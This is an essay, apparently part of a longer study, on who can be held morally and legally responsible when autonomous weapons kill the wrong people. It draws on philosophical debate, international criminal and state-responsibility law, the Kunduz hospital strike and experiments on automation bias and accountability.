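Foresight is central to Simpson and Müller's reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), which accepts that responsibility gaps like Sparrow's can occur. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But when the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed, because they knew what the children were likely to do. Even when a task is legitimate, it is negligent to give the tools for it to someone who isn't competent to use them, such as giving a car to a learner driver with nobody in the passenger seat. Simpson and Müller argue that anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous weapon that kills unjustly is negligent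 in the same way.

This is a good answer if the weapon is unreliable. But an army that relies on a weapon that has passed demanding tests isn't negligent, and the weapon may still kill the wrong people. Simpson and Müller address such cases with the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have, given its value, the cost of making it safer and who will suffer if it fails. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the official who inspected the bridge. But if it collapses after the kind of rain that comes only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

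For weapons, public authorities have to set the standard, engineers have to build to it, and commanders have to stay within the conditions it assumes. If people die because one of them failed, that person or body is to blame. But suppose the standard allows a weapon to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame for the attack on that non-combatant. They think this is permissible if the weapon puts non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology can make it.

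Simpson and Müller consider how risk is distributed as well as how many lives are saved. Suppose that each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Only 11 deaths are then expected, but the million can complain that their own risk has risen fivefold for other people's benefit. A second policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. Ten deaths are then expected, and everyone is safer, though not equally. Simpson and Müller think that a good enough autonomous weapon would be like the second policy, because one side's soldiers would no longer be in danger and the other side's civilians would be in less danger.

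Simpson and Müller's disagreement with Sparrow is narrower than it seems. He also accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically produce such cases. Under a strict standard, such cases would be uncommon. Simpson and Müller's comparison may fail if the weapon changes how often an army attacks. A government that no longer risks its own soldiers might launch twice as many attacks, and civilians could be worse off even if each attack were safer for them. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons may make going to war too easy.

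It can also be hard to tell which deaths are nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations after taking an antimalarial drug don't show whether the drug causes them more often than it should. Similarly, the families of the people on the bus can't tell from a single strike whether it was a failure the standard allows or the result of somebody's negligence. If an army doesn't count its mistakes, it can claim that the standard allows all of them.

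### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, keeps the principle that responsibility requires control, but argues that commanders have more control than Matthias and Sparrow suppose. According to his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they could give for which both of these are true:

- If they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
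- If they didn't give the order, the outcome wouldn't occur in any relevantly similar situation.

A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time controls whether that happens. A commander who sends the same weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets doesn't control whether it bombs any particular one, because in a similar situation it might have attacked a different target. But this commander does control what Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome, namely that the weapon goes on patrol and bombs either some target or none.

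Himmelreich notes that three claims can't all be true: the commander has no control over a particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for that bombing. He rejects the third and holds the commander responsible for taking the risk instead. To show that this is enough, he imagines a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but is obviously responsible.

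The commander, unlike the killer, may have had good intentions, so Himmelreich also imagines a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The rescue commander has to answer for the decision but may not deserve any blame.

This shows that there is somebody to question after an autonomous attack. But Himmelreich's probabilistic control is easy to have. Every launched munition will hit some target or none, so controlling that outcome is the same as controlling the launch. The commander who waits until after midnight has this control, but so does one who launches at noon, or one who knows nothing about the munition. To decide whether any of them is to blame, an inquiry would need to ask how large the risk was, what they knew about it and what they could have done to reduce it. Himmelreich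 leaves the conditions for blame open and says that control is at most part of what makes a person responsible.

*What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) helped to create, uses the example of a police dog to illustrate what affects responsibility besides control. If a well-trained dog behaves out of character because its surroundings change unexpectedly, the handler may have done nothing wrong. If the change was predictable or the training was poor, the handler may be entirely responsible. In both cases, the handler has the same control over whether to send the dog.

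### Agreeing in advance to take the blame

The idea behind the general's case comes from Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that blaming the machine makes no sense and that blaming the programmer would be unfair, but they deny that a person must have caused an attack to be responsible for it. Someone of high military or political rank could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do. Blaming someone without their agreement would be scapegoating, but Champagne and Tonkens think informed consent makes the arrangement fair, much as a ship's captain takes responsibility for the officers' conduct as part of the job. The person accepts the risk of punishment in return for the prestige of high office. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse the use of such robots, and they add that nobody should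 deploy them if nobody is willing to sign.

A general who signed freely, knowing that nobody could predict the weapon, can hardly complain afterwards about being punished. But some burdens can't be transferred by agreement. A woman who agrees to pay her brother's fine doesn't become guilty of his offence. If the general only signed, the punishment is like the payment of a debt. Punishing the general also does little for the relatives, who in Sparrow's view are entitled to the reasons for the killing, since the general knows no more about those reasons than they do.

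In Champagne and Tonkens's main example, the president or general who signs also decides whether to deploy the robots. That person can fairly be blamed for deploying a weapon that nobody could predict, but they controlled that decision, so this is not a case of accountability without control. The safeguard that Champagne and Tonkens hope for also requires control. They expect an officer who might be punished to work hard to make sure the robots behave properly, which is possible only if the officer can inspect the robots, restrict them or refuse to use them.

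### The nearest person

Blame can also fall on somebody who never agreed to take it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage of them, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In the words of EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

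Delegates to the CCW expert group use a related term, "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish (2024), who work for Dstl, describe it in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* as the risk that people will be included in a system mainly to satisfy a policy or to serve as a moral crumple zone. They write that such people could not be responsible or accountable. That is true only of *fair* accountability, because a court or a newspaper can still blame them.

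Boardman and McNeish also list six dimensions of human control, each of which is a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose between courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time to do so
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

The operator in Trabucco's Reaper scenario could have stopped the strike, but had very little time and may not have known that the drone would treat silence as permission. The Dstl training card points out that a person who doesn't know about a device's off switch isn't in control of it, even if a better-informed user would be. It would be fair for investigators to ask the operator what was on the screen and why there was no answer, but not to put most of the blame on the operator.

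Blaming only the operator would also be unfair to the victims' relatives, who are owed an explanation from whoever decided to treat the operator's silence as permission.

### Many hands

One reason to settle for the nearest person is that the others may be hard to identify. This is known as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it seems impossible to hold any one of them responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible when it fails. Good records can show who did what, but the problem may remain even when everybody knows this.

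Suppose an army forbids launches with more than a 10 per cent risk of attacking a civilian vehicle. The munition's classifier mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for troop transports, and three civilian vehicles are due to pass during the search, so the risk is about 3 per cent. Then three people or teams each make a small change:

- The engineers save money on night-time images, which adds one percentage point to the error rate.
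- The software team makes the classifier less strict so that it will miss fewer real targets, which adds another percentage point.
- The planner doubles the length of the search, so six civilian vehicles pass instead of three.

Each change alone would have raised the risk to about 6 per cent, well within the limit. Together they raise it to 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 per cent, assuming the classifier's mistakes are independent. Between them, these people had a great deal of control over the risk, yet each can truthfully say that their own decision was within the rules.

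Some replies to Sparrow draw on how people in an organisation share responsibility. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, treats the military hierarchy as a way of distributing responsibility among decision makers at different levels. Miller (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, gives a more detailed account, arguing that people can be jointly responsible for an outcome. He means that each individual is responsible together with the others, not that the group is guilty in some way that its members aren't. People act jointly when each intentionally does their part, believing that together they will achieve a shared end, which each has only because the others have it too.

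In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm the report from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller holds that each of them is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Miller also doesn't accept unpredictability as an excuse. If commanders and politicians used a weapon that they knew or should have known was unpredictable, they are responsible for the harm, and designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility.

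This fits the drone crew well, because its members are working together on one attack, but it fits the engineers, the software team and the planner less well. They all wanted a munition that worked, but none of them knew what the others had changed, and nobody chose a 17 per cent risk.

Miller more usefully argues that an institution can close a responsibility gap by redesigning people's roles to create responsibilities that nobody had before. For example, the army could appoint an officer to calculate the combined risk before each launch and forbid any launch over the limit. It would then be fair to blame that officer for approving a 17 per cent risk, but only because the officer has the figures and the authority to say no. Without them, the army would have created another moral crumple zone.

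Miller sees the importance of this when he discusses a weapon that an operator can override but has no time to make an informed judgement about. He holds the commanders who decided to deploy it responsible for the results. He is less helpful about the munition on the road, because he assumes that weapons nobody can override after launch are unacceptable and says little about how to assign responsibility for them. His proposal about roles could still apply to every decision people make before launch.

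He also suggests that a military unit might be criminally liable when many of its members each contributed a little to a terrible result. The unit would consist only of those jointly at fault, including people who failed to prevent or report what others did, and its commanders could receive heavier punishments than their subordinates. This would prevent people from escaping liability merely because their contributions were small. It wouldn't resolve the case of the 17 per cent risk unless somebody was at fault for failing to check how the changes added up.

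### How far each depends on the other

How much control a person must have had to be held accountable fairly depends on whether they are asked to explain a decision, blamed, or made to pay compensation. An inquiry can fairly ask people to explain any decision they made, even if it gave them little influence over the attack. Blaming them is fair only if they could also have found out about the risk and done something about it. They need not have controlled which vehicle the munition hit, just as an artillery officer can fairly be blamed for a reckless barrage without controlling where each shell lands. Compensation requires less control than blame does. Simpson and Müller allow that a drug company may owe money to a patient harmed by a drug it was right to sell, and a state could pay the families of the bus passengers on the same basis. The general who only signed could fairly owe money too,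 but could not be guilty of the killings.

Control isn't sufficient for accountability. The immune crew had as much control as anyone could require, but no one can hold it accountable. Even an army that holds inquiries and keeps good records may find that control was so divided that no individual is to blame.

Control doesn't depend on accountability. A crew can control a munition without being accountable to anyone, and making an officer accountable for a munition doesn't give the officer any power over it.

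## What the law can attribute after an unlawful attack

Legal doctrines differ on how much control a person must have had to be held responsible. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the fullest comparison of these doctrines for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons (current text December 2025) does not cover accountability for violations and refers readers to that study. But the ICRC paper does take a position on when an attack begins, which affects who can be responsible for it.

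An autonomous weapon may strike an hour after launch, and some can strike several times. Lawyers disagree about whether each strike is a separate attack, and whether an attack starts when somebody activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, because humans must make the assessments IHL requires and can make them only before activation. On this view, users must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The commander of the munition on the road would have to allow for the bus before launching, even though nobody knows it will come.

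This puts the commander's legal duties at the last moment when the commander can still influence a munition that has no live link. It also means that a human attacked the bus, even though the munition selected it as the target. This does not settle whether the attack was a crime.

### Intent, knowledge and a known error rate

A prosecutor who charges someone with attacking civilians must prove both an act and a mental element, and two treaties define these differently. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I covers attacks committed "wilfully" that kill or injure civilians. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its Article 30 also generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course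 of events".

A commander who programs a munition to attack civilian buses is guilty under both treaties, and so is one who uses a munition while virtually certain that it will attack civilians. The treaties may differ over recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it without justification. Bo and colleagues quote the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which says that "wilfully" covers a person who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but doesn't cover ordinary negligence. International criminal tribunals have taken the same view, though it remains disputed. Article 30 of the Rome Statute doesn't mention recklessness, and many scholars conclude that it excludes it. There is also a dispute over whether the Statute covers *dolus eventualis*, a concept from civil-law countries under which a person foresees a likely result and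 is reconciled to it.

The difference matters a great deal to a deployer who knows a weapon's error rate. With its 2 per cent error rate, the munition on the road has about a 55 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle during an hour's search at noon, and about a 6 per cent chance after midnight. Suppose that three commanders each launch a munition, and that each munition kills people on a bus. These are the likely results:

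| Commander | Article 30 of the Rome Statute | Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, if recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Launches at noon, knowing the risk is 55 per cent and having no pressing reason | Probably not guilty, because the commander knew that an attack on civilians was likely but not that it would happen | Has a serious case to answer |
| Launches after midnight, knowing the risk is 6 per cent | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, if the risk was justified |
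| Launches at noon without reading the test report, unaware of the risk | Not guilty | Not guilty, but may face discipline for negligence |

Taken literally, the ICRC commentary might support convicting the second commander too, because anyone who launches with a known 6 per cent risk has accepted the possibility of killing civilians. But it would also support convicting a great many artillery officers. Common-law definitions of recklessness avoid this by requiring that the risk be unjustifiable. A court would then have to consider the military reasons for the attack, what the commander did to reduce the risk, and whether a roadblock was feasible.

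The first commander's defence under Article 30 gets weaker as the search gets longer. If the noon traffic of forty civilian vehicles an hour continued for six hours, and no troop transport appeared first, the chance of an attack on a civilian vehicle would be 1 − 0.98²⁴⁰, or about 99 per cent. That is close to virtual certainty, although the classifier is no less accurate. An error rate alone is therefore weak evidence of what a commander knew, and a prosecutor also has to prove what the commander knew about the traffic and the settings.

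Intent is also difficult to infer from knowledge about many attacks taken together. A general who approves a hundred launches after midnight, knowing that each has a 6 per cent risk of hitting a civilian vehicle, can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one will. It seems wrong to conclude that the general intends to attack civilians, because any general who runs a long air campaign can be nearly certain that some pilot will make a fatal mistake. A court would have to look at each attack separately, and the known risk in each was only 6 per cent.

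The third commander is in a better legal position than the first, despite taking the same risk and knowing less about it. This gives commanders a reason not to read test reports. Bo and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, which is to use the legal review of a new weapon to inform its user manual. If the manual forbids launches in heavy traffic, a commander who launches at noon anyway gives prosecutors evidence of knowledge or intent. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may leave some users honestly unaware of a risk.

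### Control without a crime

Some writers discussed earlier expect meaningful human control to ensure that somebody is criminally responsible. Crootof (2016) gives a good reason to doubt this in *War Torts*. An operator with sound information, proper training and a well-tested weapon may make an informed decision to use it, and the weapon may still do something that seriously violates IHL. Investigators will then know who was in control, but a court can't convict that person unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reply that control wasn't meaningful if nobody could justly be convicted. But that test would count against the second commander, who researched the risk and reduced it, because such care is evidence that the commander wasn't reckless and so makes a conviction less likely.

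According to Bo and colleagues, it is unsettled whether a person who fails to abort an unlawful attack commits a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, but the Rome Statute's negotiators could not agree on a general rule about omissions. In Trabucco's Reaper scenario, where the drone treated silence as permission, a prosecutor would therefore have difficulty charging the operator, even if the operator had plenty of time to answer. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although it may help prove that a commander meant to hit civilians.

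The engineers are even harder to prosecute, although they greatly influence what the weapon does. The most suitable charge would be aiding and abetting, which under the Rome Statute requires acting "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who saved money on night-time images had no such purpose. War crimes must also have a sufficient connection to an armed conflict, and the engineer may have finished work years before the war began. An engineer who updates the software during the war would be easier to prosecute.

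Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the individuals involved in using fully autonomous weapons, and saw this as a serious objection to the weapons. Crootof accepts the gap in criminal liability but denies that it makes the weapons unlawful. She points out that a weapon's legality has never depended on whether a court could convict someone for the violations that follow from its use. She also opposes closing the gap by making negligence a war crime, because convicting people who aren't morally guilty could undermine a system of international criminal law that took decades to build.

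### Can a commander be responsible for a machine?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is responsible for a crime committed by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or refer it for prosecution. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30 sets for the people who commit the crime, so some lawyers hope the doctrine can close the accountability gap.

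Effective control means the actual ability to influence what subordinates do, and formal rank isn't enough to establish it. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes, although no direct evidence linked him to the crimes. Crootof describes this as an extreme case of strict liability and notes that tribunals have since rejected the approach. A commander is now responsible only if he or she had the practical power to prevent and punish the crimes.

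The power to punish gives legal support to the earlier point that an institution controls its people partly by making them answer for what they do. If a government made a crew immune from discipline, the crew's commander would lose some control over it. This doesn't apply to weapons, which can't be disciplined.

Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine could still apply to a machine. Some compare a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon to that with a soldier, which would make the commander responsible for failing to prevent the weapon's "crimes". The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Bo and colleagues quote, suggest that effective control might then require constant real-time monitoring and the ability to change the system's instructions, correct faults and abort the operation. The munition on the road would fail this test after launch. Even with a perfect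 radio link, a weapon might fail it by reacting faster than people can.

The case against treating the munition as a subordinate is more convincing. Command responsibility depends on somebody else having committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one because it has no intent or knowledge. Nobody can punish it either. The Rome Statute applies only to natural persons, and under the CCW expert group's principles, accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". To convict the commander on this basis, a court would have to pretend that the munition had a guilty mind.

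Command responsibility still applies to the humans in the chain of command. If the first commander's launch at noon was a war crime, a general who knew that the unit regularly launched into heavy traffic but did nothing about it could be guilty too. But if the commander launched after midnight and committed no crime, there was no crime for the general to prevent or punish. The doctrine therefore can't make a superior guilty when all the subordinates are innocent.

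Courts also differ on how much a superior has to find out. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that the superior have information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, such as reports of earlier strikes on buses. Under the Rome Statute, the question is whether the commander would have learned of the crimes by doing the job properly. Buchan and Tsagourias think doing the job properly includes keeping up with the technology, so a commander who knew that an update would make a weapon more accurate and didn't install it might be negligent.

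### The Kunduz hospital

The 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, is a useful comparison because people controlled the weapon throughout. In the early hours of 3 October, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The gunship's crew could see the building and fired at it for about half an hour.

In April 2016, US Central Command released its investigation. The crew had meant to attack a different building, several hundred metres away, which Taliban fighters were believed to hold. They had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. Some of the aircraft's communications then failed. When the coordinates they had received led to an open field, they looked for a building that matched the target's description and settled on the hospital. Shortly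 before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list but didn't notice the match.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that none of them knew the building was a hospital. The military brought no criminal charges, but it took administrative or disciplinary action against sixteen people, including a general. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because that term is typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF had called for an independent investigation and objected that the military had investigated itself.

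Votel's explanation leaves out the argument that recklessness is enough. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I or the Rome Statute, so its military wasn't bound to apply either treaty's definition. His explanation also accounts better for why no one was charged with war crimes than for why no one was charged at all. As Bo and colleagues note, ordinary American laws on negligent deaths might cover some conduct in war. The military itself decided whether anyone at Kunduz was negligent enough to be prosecuted.

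The crew controlled the guns in the causal sense and could have stopped firing at any moment. But they lacked correct information about the building, so they didn't have meaningful control by Article 36's standard. The difficulty over intent arose without an autonomous targeting system. Adding one to the aircraft might have made that difficulty more common and left investigators with fewer people to ask why they had chosen that building.

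Sixteen people were still held accountable, through consequences that didn't require proof of a guilty mind. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, regards such administrative accountability as overlooked, and Bo and colleagues think it matters particularly for autonomous weapons. Administrative investigations can deal with incidents that fall short of war crimes, and with failures that no single person caused. At Kunduz, these failures included the missing list and the staff not comparing it with the coordinates. But the armed forces usually run these investigations themselves, so the victims' families have to trust the institution that killed their relatives.

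### What a state answers for

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001. They don't require damage, and they don't require fault unless the obligation itself does. A responsible state must stop the violation if it is continuing and make full reparation for any injury, even if no court has convicted anyone.

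Attribution depends on control in some cases but not in others. Soldiers are part of the state, so the state is responsible for their official conduct even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the army forbids launches at noon and a commander launches anyway, the state is responsible even if it had lost control of the commander. The law attributes a private company's conduct to the state mainly if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the state buys a defective classifier that a company developed independently, and doesn't conduct a proper legal review of the weapon, the state may be responsible for its own failure.

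*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) maintains that a state is always responsible for the effects of an autonomous weapon through the commander who authorises its use. It also considers future weapons that could change their own rules beyond any limits set in advance, and proposes treating them like organs of the state, so that their actions are directly attributable to the state. This would remove any need to find a human decision behind each strike, but it would satisfy only the first condition, attribution, and a lawyer would still have to show that the strike breached an obligation.

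Fault can matter again under the second condition. IHL forbids making civilians "the object of attack". Some lawyers think only a deliberate attack breaks this rule, while others would include negligent ones. The proportionality rule also depends on what the attacker expected. The United States told the CCW expert group that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland argued that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including when these result from a malfunction. The two positions are closer than they appear, because Switzerland was referring to unlawful acts, and the dispute is partly over which acts are unlawful.

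It would be odd to call the attack on the bus a malfunction, because the classifier was expected to do this in 2 per cent of cases, according to the test report. The United States could still argue that the attack was an accident. To assess that argument, a tribunal would have to decide how much care IHL requires. One common proposal, reported by Bo and colleagues, is to ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. By that standard, the state is probably responsible for the launch at noon but may not be responsible for the launch after midnight.

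State responsibility can also cover what happened before and after the attack. A state may be responsible for failing to train its forces in IHL or to provide them with legal advisers. In a later post for the ICRC (2023), the SIPRI researchers emphasise that states have a legal duty to prevent and suppress violations, so a state that never investigates a violation may commit a second one. In practice, other states seldom complain about such failures unless they lead to an unlawful attack, and states have little obligation to publish their weapon reviews.

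Even a strong claim needs a forum, and these rules mainly cover claims between states, so the families of the people on the bus would usually need a government to act for them. Crootof gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, where the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy did not publicly punish anyone.

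### Making states pay without a guilty person

Crootof's proposal for "war torts" starts from cases in which an autonomous weapon does something that seriously violates IHL, though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Tort law developed in response to the many accidental injuries that machines caused during the Industrial Revolution, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons call for a similar development in international law. She defines war torts as serious violations of IHL that give rise to state responsibility, and argues for strict liability, under which a victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

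She would make states liable instead of individuals because states choose which weapons to buy and can afford to pay. She thinks this mostly requires clarifying existing law so that what an autonomous weapon does is attributable to the state that fields it. A separate name would help because people now call almost every serious violation a war crime, which suggests that somebody must be morally guilty. In her view, governments often resist this accusation more than paying. The United States offered compensation soon after it shot down the Iranian airliner, but wouldn't accept that it had committed an atrocity.

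A war tort still has to be a serious violation of IHL, and the launch after midnight may have been lawful. Strict liability helps the families on the bus only if a tribunal treats the strike on civilians as a violation regardless of how careful the commander was, and states dispute that point. Michael Reisman, a lawyer whom Crootof quotes, has proposed a broader duty to compensate civilians for unintended injuries, which would cover the bus whether or not the attack was lawful. It would also cost states more, and Crootof acknowledges that they have shown little interest in international tort law. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

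People want more from accountability than money. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, starts from the principle that people must be able to make other people answer for killing. A payment from a finance ministry doesn't meet that demand, particularly if the state admits nothing. The money can still matter to a family that has lost its main earner, and Crootof's proposal doesn't prevent a court from also convicting someone who was guilty.

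### When lack of control is the violation

Criminal responsibility depends heavily on control, since the accused must have done something that led to the attack, with the required knowledge or intent. Command responsibility requires control over other people. A state's responsibility for its own soldiers doesn't depend on control over the particular act. Under Crootof's proposal, a state would also have to pay for what its weapon did, even if nobody could have controlled the weapon. A treaty that requires human control would therefore make some prosecutions easier, but victims could receive compensation without such a treaty.

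Lack of control can also be a reason for holding someone responsible. The ICRC argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful, if its users can't understand, predict or explain its behavior well enough to direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. The ICRC would probably include weapons that keep learning after launch. If an army used such a weapon on the road, its inability to control the weapon would be evidence of the state's violation, and the commander couldn't use it as an excuse either. Crootof considers the reckless use in a city of a weapon that can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones an easy case for a war crimes prosecution. The person responsible chose to launch the weapon despite having no control over whom it would kill.

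## Whether being accountable changes how weapons are used

Trabucco's argument for treating accountability as separate from human control depends on the premise that accountability has no effect on how an autonomous weapon performs. That premise would be false if people choose, supervise or correct weapons differently when they expect to answer for the results.

Accountability could affect a weapon's results in three ways. A deployer who expects to be questioned might choose another weapon or stricter settings. A supervisor might check the machine's choice of target more carefully before letting it fire. An investigation might expose a fault that engineers or trainers then correct, although this helps only in later attacks. The evidence for each of the three is of a different kind. Political scientists have measured whether an international court deters killing in war, psychologists have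 run experiments on checking, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a well-documented case of correction.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an army's autonomous weapons carry out 1,000 engagements, and 2 per cent of them would hit the wrong target if nobody stepped in.

| | Wrong strikes in 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|
| No supervisor, and no limits on where the army uses the weapons | 20 |
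| A supervisor who stops 40 per cent of the wrong strikes | 12 |
| A supervisor who stops 60 per cent of the wrong strikes | 8 |
| No supervisor, but the army uses the weapons only where their error rate is 0.5 per cent | 5 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks would be wrong strikes. If a supervisor stops 60 per cent of these when accountable and 40 per cent otherwise, accountability prevents four wrong strikes. With no supervisor, accountability can reduce mistakes only by changing how the weapons are designed and deployed. Commanders who expect to explain every mistake might use the weapons only in open country at night, where the error rate is 0.5 per cent. This would leave five wrong strikes, fewer than with either supervisor, but it does more good only if the army can find 1,000 targets there. If it can find only 400, it will make two mistakes and give up 600 attacks, some of which might have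 protected its own troops.

Supervisors can also be wrong when they intervene. Of the 1,000 engagements, 980 would hit the right target. If accountability makes the supervisor nervous enough to stop an extra 2 per cent of those, the army loses about 20 good strikes to prevent four bad ones. An army might accept that for munitions that attack trucks, but for a ship's missile defences, each of the 20 lost strikes might be an incoming missile that gets through.

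### Checking the machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, they follow the machine's recommendation even though better information in front of them contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka studied students' reliance on an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching some gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid wasn't,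 but they followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six, and only one student never followed it.

The aid was still useful. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. The students with the aid guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. So warning people that a machine is unreliable isn't enough, because these students already thought the aid was worse than it was and still didn't check.

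In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability would help. Students again did a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their responses, some for their speed and some for how well they followed the moving target, and held a comparison group accountable for none of these. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or for following the target did not reduce these errors.

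This result suggests that if an army's rules judge an air-defence crew by how quickly it fires, being accountable may not make the crew check the target. It is also a reason to specify what people must answer for when adding "accountability" to a list of requirements.

The experiment closest to a military one is in Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). Fifty-two students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. Mistakes in the simulation harmed no one, and if the students were divided evenly between the two aids and the two levels of accountability, each group had only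 13, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation gave them chances to make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports more checking among students and commercial pilots who felt accountable. A careful pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, so these findings don't show that the feeling caused the checking.

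The pilots may not have responded because they already expect to answer for everything they do in a cockpit, so the researchers' instructions added little. Students taking part for course credit have more room to improve. If so, soldiers who already work under military discipline might not change much either when a treaty adds another duty to report.

Participants in the student experiments may also have been responding to the researcher in the room rather than to accountability. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) tested this with 40 people who played a computer game that involved sharing resources with an automated partner. Wilkins told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared, in their own scores and in the partner's scores, but not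 significantly in the combined score. The prospect of an interview therefore seems to have changed how people treated the machine without clearly improving their joint result. The comparison also favours finding an effect, because people who think nobody is recording the results have an unusually good reason not to try.

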